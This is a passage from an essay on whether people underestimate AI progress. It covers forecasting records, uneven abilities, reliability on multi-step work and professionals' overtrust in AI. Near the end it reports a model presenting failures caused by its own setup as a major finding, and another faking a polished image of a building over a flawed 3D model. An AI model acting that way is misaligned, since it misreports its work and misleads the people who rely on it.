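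Santoro and Monin found that people who had just read about AI's progress placed more value on the traits AI seemed to lack, but no less on the traits it shared with humans. Santoro and Monin had also expected the shared traits to lose value, but these readers considered logic as essential to being human as the other participants did. Although Santoro and Monin named their result the "AI effect", it differs from Tesler's remark, which implies that reasoning stops counting once machines can do it.

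The studies also asked about being human rather than being intelligent. Somebody can think that love is essential to humanity and still judge a machine's mathematics accurately. The studies therefore give no direct evidence that people underestimate AI's level or its rate of progress. They also didn't follow people who had set a standard and then seen a machine meet it. Santoro and Monin acknowledge in their summary for SPSP, a society of psychologists, that they ran the studies before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and that regular users may no longer find the advances threatening.

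Learning what AI can do may even have the reverse effect on some people. Kim and McGill found in *AI-induced dehumanization* that when virtual assistants and robots showed social and emotional abilities, people credited them with a more humanlike mind. This made machines and humans seem more alike, which also changed how people saw other humans.

### Attention to the flaws that remain

People might also miss progress even when their standards stay the same. In 2026 a software engineer who had been writing all their code with AI for months argued that experts concentrate on whatever a system still gets wrong. The engineer compared them to a writing teacher who gives only kind, vague remarks to weak students but can list a dozen faults in the best student's work. The engineer argued that as models improve, users become more frustrated with the remaining flaws and notice the gains less, so they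 expect too little of the next model.

Observers could underestimate progress even if users remember every flaw accurately. Suppose an engineer gives a model 100 tasks a month, and its monthly failures fall from 20 to 5 over a year. If the engineer tells colleagues about the three most annoying failures each month, they will hear as many complaints at the end of the year as at the start.

This is still a hypothesis. It rests on one person's change of mind, the views of some colleagues who use AI heavily and don't expect it to replace engineers within ten years, and a comparison of replies from two Claude models released less than five months apart. The colleagues may have better reasons than irritation, such as knowing that the remaining flaws are the ones that make a human engineer necessary. Surveys also suggest that heavy users think more highly of AI than light users do, although an expert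 could think highly of today's model and still expect too little of the next.

One earlier result fits the hypothesis. Technical workers METR surveyed thought AI's effect on the value of their work had grown by about 54% in the year to March 2026, but expected it to grow by only 25% the next year. But the workers might have expected a slowdown for many reasons, and it isn't yet known whether they were wrong.

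Researchers could test the idea more directly by randomly dividing experienced users into two groups. One would spend a few hours recording the current model's mistakes, while the other would run the same tasks on the current model and its predecessor. Both would then predict how well the next model would do on a fixed set of tasks. If the hypothesis is right, the group that recorded mistakes should give lower and less accurate predictions. If its predictions were lower but more accurate, that would suggest that attention to flaws improves predictions rather than biasing them.

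### When it is fair to change a test

Three questions help to separate a fair revision from an excuse:

- Did the person declare the standard before a machine met the old one?
- Does the new standard predict something that the old one missed?
- Would people call a person who failed it unintelligent?

The complaint that Deep Blue could only play chess reflected a standard some observers already held. Hofstadter and Kasparov had both said beforehand that a champion machine would be able to do much more. Their standard was breadth, but they mistakenly thought chess could test for it. Other standards appear only after a machine meets the old one. After the 1996 match, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested the board game Go or a tax return that doesn't lead to an audit. AlphaGo later beat the world's best Go players, and Santoro noticed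 that people discussing it soon turned to what AI still couldn't do. Anyone proposing a test can guard against this by writing down what they would conclude if a machine passed.

A useful new standard also leads to different predictions. Davis's questions about bishops and checkmate meet this requirement because a beginner can answer them and Deep Blue couldn't, a weakness that its game results couldn't have revealed. Davis also argued that people can step outside a game and think about it, and that this was how Kasparov found the machine's weaknesses in 1996. A stronger version of the machine won anyway in 1997, so this ability no longer predicted who would win at chess, though it might still matter elsewhere. Searle's requirement that an intelligent machine be conscious may be right as a requirement for having a mind, but it doesn't help predict which tasks a machine will manage, so it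 can't be used to tell whether AI is improving.

The third question helps identify standards that have risen above the human level. Most people can't write good music or beat a chess champion, and nobody calls them unintelligent for it, so a machine's failure at either is poor evidence that it lacks intelligence. Even the car wash question looks doubtful by this measure, since more than a quarter of the people who tried it chose to walk. But a test can be unfair to machines even if failing it would be alarming in a person. It would be worrying if an adult could spell "strawberry" but not count its r's, whereas chatbots make this mistake largely because of tokenization.

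## Forecasts made from current weaknesses, and how they turned out

A forecast with a number and a date is hard to change afterwards, unlike a standard for intelligence, which people can change without noticing. Since 2021 several groups have collected such forecasts about AI. Most of the forecasts about mathematics and exams were too low, some by a very large margin. The best-known forecasts that were too high were about driving, hospital work and human labour in general.

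### The MATH contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest with $5,000 in prizes for each question. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. In *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022), he recalls somebody calling the dataset pointless because its problems were so far beyond what AI could do. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025.

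AI passed 50% three years early. The table also covers MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level.

| Benchmark and date | Year of forecast | Forecast | Result | Size of miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| MATH, June 2023 | 2021 | 21% | 69.6% | 49 points too low |
| MATH, June 2025 | 2021 | 52% | at least 94.8% | at least 43 points too low |
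| MMLU, June 2022 | 2021 | 57.1% | 68% | 11 points too low |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 2022 | 72.5% | 86.4% | 14 points too low |

The 94.8% comes from the public forecasting site Metaculus, where Barnett (2021) asked *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. The question closed on 1 January 2025, six months before the contest's last date.

The first miss was partly luck. Google released Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the date the forecasts were for. A day earlier the best score was still about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. Timing doesn't explain the even larger miss a year later.

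The forecasters allowed for a curve in benchmark scores but badly underestimated the speed of progress. Scores tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and log-odds adjust for this pattern. The forecasters expected log-odds to rise by about 0.7 in the first ten months and by 0.5 to 0.9 in each later year. The actual rise in the first ten months was 2.6.

Other skilled forecasters made the same mistake. Steinhardt paid the respected group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and they gave only about a 25% chance that the score would exceed 50.3% even by then. On the two remaining benchmarks, AI improved somewhat faster than the contest's forecasters expected at understanding videos, and somewhat more slowly at classifying pictures altered to cause errors.

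Some forecasters did better in the next round. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that both results fell well within the range Steinhardt had forecast in July 2022. Metaculus users did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters were again too low on MMLU. They predicted 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods should already give 74.2%.

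Steinhardt had expected AI experts to do worse than professional forecasters, based on what the experts said in informal conversations. When experts made formal forecasts with a little money at stake, they did better. He suspects that effort explains part of the difference, and that experts who bother to register a forecast may be better informed than those who don't.

### The 2022 tournament

Experts also beat generalists on AI in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that later happened:

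| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, or about 1 in 43. But the same general improvement in language models contributed to all four surprises, so they weren't independent.

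Old information explains some of the superforecasters' error. In the first round they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva reached 50% around the time they were making their predictions. Steinhardt says the superforecasters had failed to predict Minerva, and the experts may have done better simply because they heard about it in time. The experts' median for 2024 was 80%. Systems had reached 94.8% by the end of that year, so the experts were at most about 15 points too low.

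When AI systems won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), close observers were much less surprised than they would have been in 2022. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the result was a small step, because systems could already solve easy and medium competition problems. The winning systems did not solve the exam's one really hard problem.

### Forecasts since 2025

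In a survey about 2025, the median forecast was much closer to the actual results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, many early in their AI careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unusually optimistic. OpenAI's o3 model raised some of the starting scores around the time of the survey.

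| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Size of miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
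| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |

The same forecasters did worse on some questions about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

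The FrontierMath forecast came before Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. That was a gain of about 93 points in 14 months, while a similar gain on MATH had taken almost three and a half years. The Tier 4 result shows that a low score is a poor guide to how long a benchmark will stay hard, though it isn't a forecasting miss without a prediction to compare it with.

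A panel of experts also underestimated how soon AI would contribute to the most famous problems in mathematics. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. (There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize.) The 277 experts answered in August and September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

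AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem on the flow of fluids, about a year later. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026) dates OpenAI's statement on the problem to 8 September 2026. The experts' 60% forecast was not exactly an error, but they seem to have expected a longer wait. If the chance were the same every year until the end of 2040, 60% overall would mean only about 6% in the first year.

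When the panel answered again in April and May 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecast made in January 2026 of the length of software tasks AI could complete by the end of the year. By early March, the forecaster already considered it clearly too conservative.

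### Forecasts that were too high

Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. More than forty years after his 1985 deadline, AI still can't do all human work.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and perform procedures, so even a program that read every scan correctly would not do the whole job.

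Driverless cars also arrived later than their promoters promised. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla's first small taxi service opened in Austin in June 2025, with employees riding in the cars. Another company, Waymo, did open a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but it had to expand city by city.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came close to repeating Simon's mistake of expecting everything else to follow from success at something hard. In *Grant Sanderson*, his interview with the creator of a popular mathematics channel, Patel recalls asking Sanderson three years earlier whether an AI that won Olympiad gold would simply be AGI. Sanderson had replied that it would be one more benchmark, an answer Patel now calls wise and correct.

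### Why some gaps close and others last

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, gives four reasons to expect AI to stay uneven. The first is that some results are easier to check than others. If a program can tell right answers from wrong ones, developers can use it to reward a model during training, and the model can practise until it becomes very good. This works for mathematics and code, but much less well for a business strategy that may take years to succeed or fail, or for arranging a child's summer camps around friends, dates and reviews.

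Toner's second reason is that some work depends on context that nobody has written down, whereas a programmer can paste a codebase into a model's input. One of her colleagues manages research grants and has to know which guidance documents are out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Her third reason is that some users face adversaries. A military system's enemies have every reason to try to trick it, a problem that scientists don't have with their AI assistants.

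Toner's fourth reason is physical work. Her husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment, finds out why they don't quite work, and builds others. She doubts that an AI without that kind of experience could advise him as well as a senior scientist could over a video call.

This list fits much of the forecasting record. Forecasters most underestimated progress in competition mathematics, which is easy to check and needs little outside context. In Steinhardt's contest, progress fell short of forecasts only on the benchmark that involved an adversary. Driving takes place in the physical world, and much of a radiologist's work depends on context. Letter counting, which is very easy to check, improved within months of the jokes about models miscounting the r's in "strawberry".

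Two results are exceptions. AI revenue depends on how useful AI is in messy workplaces, yet the final total was almost twice the median forecast. SWE-bench tests software repairs, which are easy to check, but the median forecast for it was too high. Toner also compiled her list after most of these results were known. A better test would be to rate new tasks on all four causes now, predict which weaknesses will last, and compare the predictions with the results in a few years.

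Toner thinks AI could be very disruptive while remaining bad at some things, and that it may eventually beat people at most or all tasks. She doesn't think lasting unevenness means progress will be slow or harmless. Her argument implies that the order and timing of new abilities matter more to forecasters than the date when AI beats people at everything.

### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Forecasters have much less to go on when AI can't do a task at all. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but misses abilities that haven't appeared yet. Extrapolation therefore tends to underestimate the speed and breadth of progress.

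Erdil points to a table of what AI could and couldn't do, made by the AI researcher Andrew Ng in 2016. The table left out question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, all of which were important by 2025. An economist who had used the table to estimate AI's future value would have missed most of it.

Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu made this mistake in 2024, when he estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation starts with the 20% of work, measured by wages, that language models could affect. It then assumes that automation would be worthwhile for 23% of that work, or 4.6% of the total. On those tasks, a 15% cut in costs raises productivity by about 17.6%. Multiplying gives

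$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.176 \approx 0.8\%$$

which is close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil considers this reasonable for a better version of the language models of 2024. But if later systems can do half of all work rather than 20%, the same formula gives 2%, even with no change in the other numbers.

Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, written in late 2024, starts from the same gap in the evidence but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that people test AI on tasks that are easy to test, so they miss the obstacles in tasks that are harder to test. Its example is a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics and swimming. The robot seems about to win everything, until somebody notices that it has never faced an opponent or played with a teammate.

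Erdil's view on speed has held up better since 2021, at least for tasks with clear answers. That doesn't refute the Second Thoughts essay, which said that AI was improving quickly and still had a long way to go. The two essays mainly disagree about what to assume where there is no evidence. Erdil uses the human brain as proof that a task is possible and asks how much computing it should take. Second Thoughts assumes that unknown tasks will probably bring unknown difficulties.

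The 2025 survey partly supports Erdil's distinction. Forecasters did reasonably well on benchmarks where AI already had some success, whereas in 2021 they did very badly on MATH, where it had almost none. But their largest miss of 2025, in percentage points, was on Cybench, where AI already scored 35%, and their second largest was on OSWorld, where it already scored 24.5%.

### Karpathy and Patel change their minds

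Karpathy changed his opinion of AI agents within about two months. In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away and that the agents fell far short of the industry's claims. He insisted that even the ten-year forecast was optimistic. *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) lists his reasons, including the agents' weak reasoning and trouble using tools.

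In November, Andrej Karpathy still wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents. In December the proportions were reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). He thought Claude and Codex had crossed a threshold of coherence that month, and was impressed that they kept working on problems after a person would have given up.

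Karpathy still complained that coding agents made wrong assumptions, failed to ask questions and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He changed his mind about how capable they were because they had become useful despite these weaknesses. That change doesn't show that his ten-year forecast for AGI was wrong or that he had abandoned it.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and expects it to equal or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030.

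Mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Two years later they won Olympiad gold, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. Patel also cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks is twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI helps with the research. Over the summer, the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000.

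Patel accepts that AI has advanced mainly in the parts of mathematics where results are easy to check. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without those abilities. He thinks they matter even less in AI research, where companies mostly want methods that make models train faster or perform better, whether or not anyone understands why.

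This comparison is the weakest part of his argument. A computer can check a proof cheaply, but researchers may need an expensive training run to find out whether an idea improves a large model. If so, AI could produce good ideas much faster than anyone could test them.

### Erdil's longer forecast

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) records his discussion on 27 November with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He gives a 10–20% chance that AI will set off an extremely rapid burst of progress within three years by improving its own software, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

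Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether better software alone is enough to greatly speed up AI progress. In the scenario Kokotajlo expects, companies have a fixed amount of computing power and roughly fixed data from the outside world. AI finds ways to use both more efficiently, and the better AI that results finds further improvements. Perhaps ten years of progress would then take six months. Erdil accepts that this could happen, but doesn't think there is enough evidence to be confident that the cycle would continue for so long.

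Erdil's forecast doesn't depend on thinking that today's models are stupid. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large video game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Folding laundry is the kind of physical skill on which Moravec's paradox would suggest slow progress. A forecaster can also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still give a late date for full automation. Epoch AI notes that Erdil differs importantly from forecasters with shorter timelines because he considers benchmarks a less reliable guide to how much work AI can take over.

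Erdil's 2025 essay includes a rough calculation of the chance of human-level AI by 2030. He assumed that researchers already had enough computing power to run and train a system like the brain, but still had to discover a good enough algorithm. He put the computing needed for that search somewhere between what people had already spent, perhaps $10^{30}$ operations, and a limit of $10^{45}$ for everything evolution could have used. If every power of ten in between is equally likely, and the total spent grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success is

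$$\frac{\log_{10}(1000)}{45-30} = \frac{3}{15} = 20\%$$

He halved this to allow for mistakes in the model, which gave 10%. But he thought the real figure should be significantly higher, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The result also depends heavily on the upper limit, which is very uncertain. If the search needed at most $10^{40}$ operations, the first calculation would give 30%.

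Patel's and Erdil's forecasts overlap more than their headline dates suggest, since a median of 2040 leaves a substantial chance of a much earlier date. Patel writes that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on much more than he had expected, including that society needs a plan in either case.

### Unevenness or general caution?

The 2022 tournament provides good evidence against the idea that forecasters underestimate AI simply because they expect too little change in everything. Participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, depending on the group, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the total was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, a result that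 too much caution would not produce.

It is harder to show that AI's uneven abilities caused the underestimates. If forecasters judged tasks by how hard they are for people, they should have been too pessimistic about mathematics and too optimistic about driving, and many were. But mathematics is also easy to check and driving is physical, so the causes Toner identifies would produce the same pattern. In the 2025 survey, the errors did not closely follow human difficulty. Forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath, which very few people can do, and too low for OSWorld, which consists of simple computer tasks.

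Forecasters gave several explanations for their errors. On Cybench, some said the benchmark seemed hard and that they didn't extrapolate from past scores. They may have assumed that tasks hard for people would also be hard for AI. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that made their models look dangerous. Many expected revenue to double or triple each year, based on past growth, but it grew almost fivefold. Epoch AI doesn't describe anyone citing a silly failure on an unrelated task.

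Slow reactions to new evidence may matter more. After METR published its report on Anthropic in November 2026, many forecasters moved their dates closer. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks most of them moved in the right direction but should have done so months earlier, because the companies had already described how fast they were progressing. He also worries that some are now overreacting.

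Unevenness can lead forecasters to underestimate progress when they assume that AI must overcome a weakness before it can advance elsewhere. Patel had argued for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn limited their usefulness at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he still believes this, but he has shortened his forecast because he now thinks AI can speed up AI research before it has learned to do most other jobs.

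## When weaknesses should weigh heavily

A weakness can make an AI system useless for a job even if it reveals little about the system's other abilities. Most jobs involve many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. Sceptics therefore have a good case against relying on AI for work today. People have also repeatedly trusted AI where they shouldn't have, and a system can score well on a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

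### Work made of many steps

Suppose a job has $n$ steps, a system gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the job. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the job is

$$P(\text{job}) = p^n$$

A system that is 98% reliable at each step completes a 20-step job 67% of the time, while one that is 99.5% reliable completes it 90% of the time. Someone who tested the two systems one step at a time would barely notice the difference in reliability.

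The same formula explains why progress can look sudden. Suppose developers keep halving the failure rate per step:

| Failure rate per step | Success on a 20-step job | Success on a 100-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 12% | almost 0% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 78% | 28% |
| 0.625% | 88% | 53% |

After the failure rate per step has halved twice, the 100-step job is still nearly impossible. Three more halvings raise the job's success rate to 53%. An observer who tested only the whole job would report no progress for a long time and then a breakthrough, although the failure rate per step fell by half each time.

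A step that always fails hides all progress on the other steps. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and a system gets each of 19 right 90% of the time but can never do the other, logging in to the customer's database. It completes no jobs. Developers raise the 19 steps to 99.5% each, and it still completes none. Then they make the login equally reliable, and the success rate jumps from 0% to 90%. If they had fixed the login first, the rate would have risen only to 13%. An employer would be right not to hand over the job until the login worked, but wrong to conclude before then that the system wasn't improving.

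Results on long tasks sometimes change this fast. In the strategy video game Slay the Spire, a player makes a long series of decisions and can lose everything along the way. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models could barely win at first, but six months later they were winning more than nine runs in ten at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, won only 20% of runs, while top human players win about 85%.

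Office work may be following a similar path. AutomationBench has 600 tasks in simulated business software, and a task counts as passed only if every check passes, according to EvalScope's *automation bench*. LLM Stats lists Claude Fable 5 at 17.4%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%. The two Fable scores may come from different versions of the test. But if both are pass rates, and each task had ten independent checks, raising the chance of passing each check from 84% to 94% would triple the score.

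Real mistakes needn't ruin a job, because the system or its user may catch them. Suppose a system fails at 2% of steps, but notices three-quarters of its mistakes and retries those steps once. Its failure rate per step falls to about 0.5%, and it completes a 20-step job 90% of the time. A system that can't recognise its own bad work gains nothing from being allowed to retry.

A single score can also overstate how consistent a model is. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on a test that uses real spreadsheets and financial reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy across attempts could have been as high as 92.5%, if it answered each of the remaining questions correctly four times out of five.

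METR's time horizon has to be read with this in mind, since it usually describes tasks that a model completes only half the time. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same for every hour of work, a model with a horizon of $h$ can complete tasks of length $t$ with success rate $s$, where

$$t = h\,\log_2\frac{1}{s}$$

With a horizon of ten hours, an employer who needs 80% success can hand over tasks that take a person about 3.2 hours, but one who needs 99% success can hand over only those that take less than nine minutes.

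Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even the 80% figures are too optimistic for real work, because benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew between June and October 2026, but far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a good reason to distrust those extrapolations for workplace tasks. It is weaker evidence about the models themselves, because the results may also depend on which tasks employees assign and how well they explain them.

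### Consultants who trusted GPT-4

People don't always notice when they have reached a system's weak point. A 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which introduced the idea of the jagged frontier, tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked on tasks that suited GPT-4, such as inventing and marketing a new shoe. With the model's help, they completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 40% better.

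Other consultants had to advise a fictional clothing company on which of its brands to invest in. They received a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with managers held details that changed the answer. About 84% of those working without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used it after a short training in how to do so. Graders gave the AI users higher marks for how they presented their recommendations, even when the recommendations were wrong.

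The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would fail. The result therefore can't show how often consultants run into such tasks, or whether AI helps them overall. It is strong evidence that relying on a model can lead skilled professionals to make a mistake they would probably have avoided alone, and that polished writing makes the mistake harder for others to spot. Some participants in the Dreyfuss and Raux experiment overused an AI in a similar way.

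### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR's 2025 trial tested people on work they knew very well. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results amount to this:

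| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| What the programmers expected beforehand | 76 |
| What they believed afterwards | 80 |
| What METR measured | 119 |

The programmers were slower with AI but thought afterwards that it had made them faster. Experts in economics and machine learning had also wrongly predicted that AI would save the programmers nearly 40% of their time.

A system can slow people down even if it often succeeds. Suppose a programming task takes an hour by hand. Writing instructions for the AI and checking its work takes 25 minutes, and if the work is bad, the programmer has to start again by hand. AI then saves time on average only if it succeeds more than about 42% of the time (25/60). Programmers who know their code well and have high standards finish faster by hand and reject more of the AI's attempts, so AI is less likely to save them time.

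Another METR study from 2025 shows that test scores can greatly overstate how much of a model's work is acceptable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from similar projects, and its code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time. When METR staff reviewed code that had passed, none of it was ready to use as it stood. They found missing documentation, too few tests and poor code quality.

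The slowdown is less certain than the programmers' overconfidence. With so few people in the trial, the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Among programmers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, they took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

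METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the experiment tended to miss the people and work that AI helped most. By November 2026, METR attributed most of the increase in the pace of Anthropic's research to AI's help.

The 2025 trial is therefore good evidence that people can overrate AI, as the programmers in it did, but it doesn't reliably show how AI affects programmers now. Anyone who still quotes its 19% slowdown as a current fact is underrating AI.

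### Whole tasks at Epoch AI

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee, and got one attempt at each task with no human help. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another's work.

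Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier requirements.

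Most of the mistakes were errors of judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text to work with, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about what the models could do. When Fable 5.1 had to design a chart in Epoch AI's style, it included so much information that the chart was hard to follow, though it had seen many good examples. The models did better at coding and data analysis.

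Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models a few weeks later. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it harder for them to catch their mistakes.

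These results come from one small organisation with demanding standards, and its staff judged a few tasks by hand. Epoch AI also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that work. A headline that AI failed every task therefore leaves out one it no longer fails. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in under a month while the number of tasks completed to standard stayed at zero.

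AI's success rate on freelance work is also low but rising fast. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real projects, such as floor plans, animations and web apps, and counts a project as automated only if human judges rate the AI's work at least as highly as a professional's. The best system automated 2.5% of the projects at the index's launch, and Claude Fable 5 later automated 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. At that rate, a client would still have to reject the AI's work on about five projects in six.

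Some of the rejected work looked fine at first. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes an architecture project in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while the underlying 3D model was still flawed. When the organisers tried replacing their human judges with AI ones, GPT-5.5's score came out almost three times too high. The AI judges still ranked the models in the right order, so they could be used to compare models but not to decide whether a client should accept the work.

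The harshest recent scores come from GDPx, a benchmark of 206 long professional tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026) chose the tasks from 11 fields where they expect AI to matter most. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that when GDPx launched on 2 November, the best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In one task, the model works on the purchase of a snack company and has about 2,000 files to search. A zero on that task is a good reason not to let AI handle such a deal unsupervised. But a model that got almost everything right and missed a clause in one contract could get the same zero as a model that understood nothing.

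### How a high score can mislead

The sceptic can also question the successes. Mitchell argues that benchmarks often exaggerate what AI can do, partly because models may have seen the questions before. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Exams written for people have a related flaw when used to test AI. The designers of the bar exam, for example, never had to allow for a candidate who had memorised a large part of the internet.

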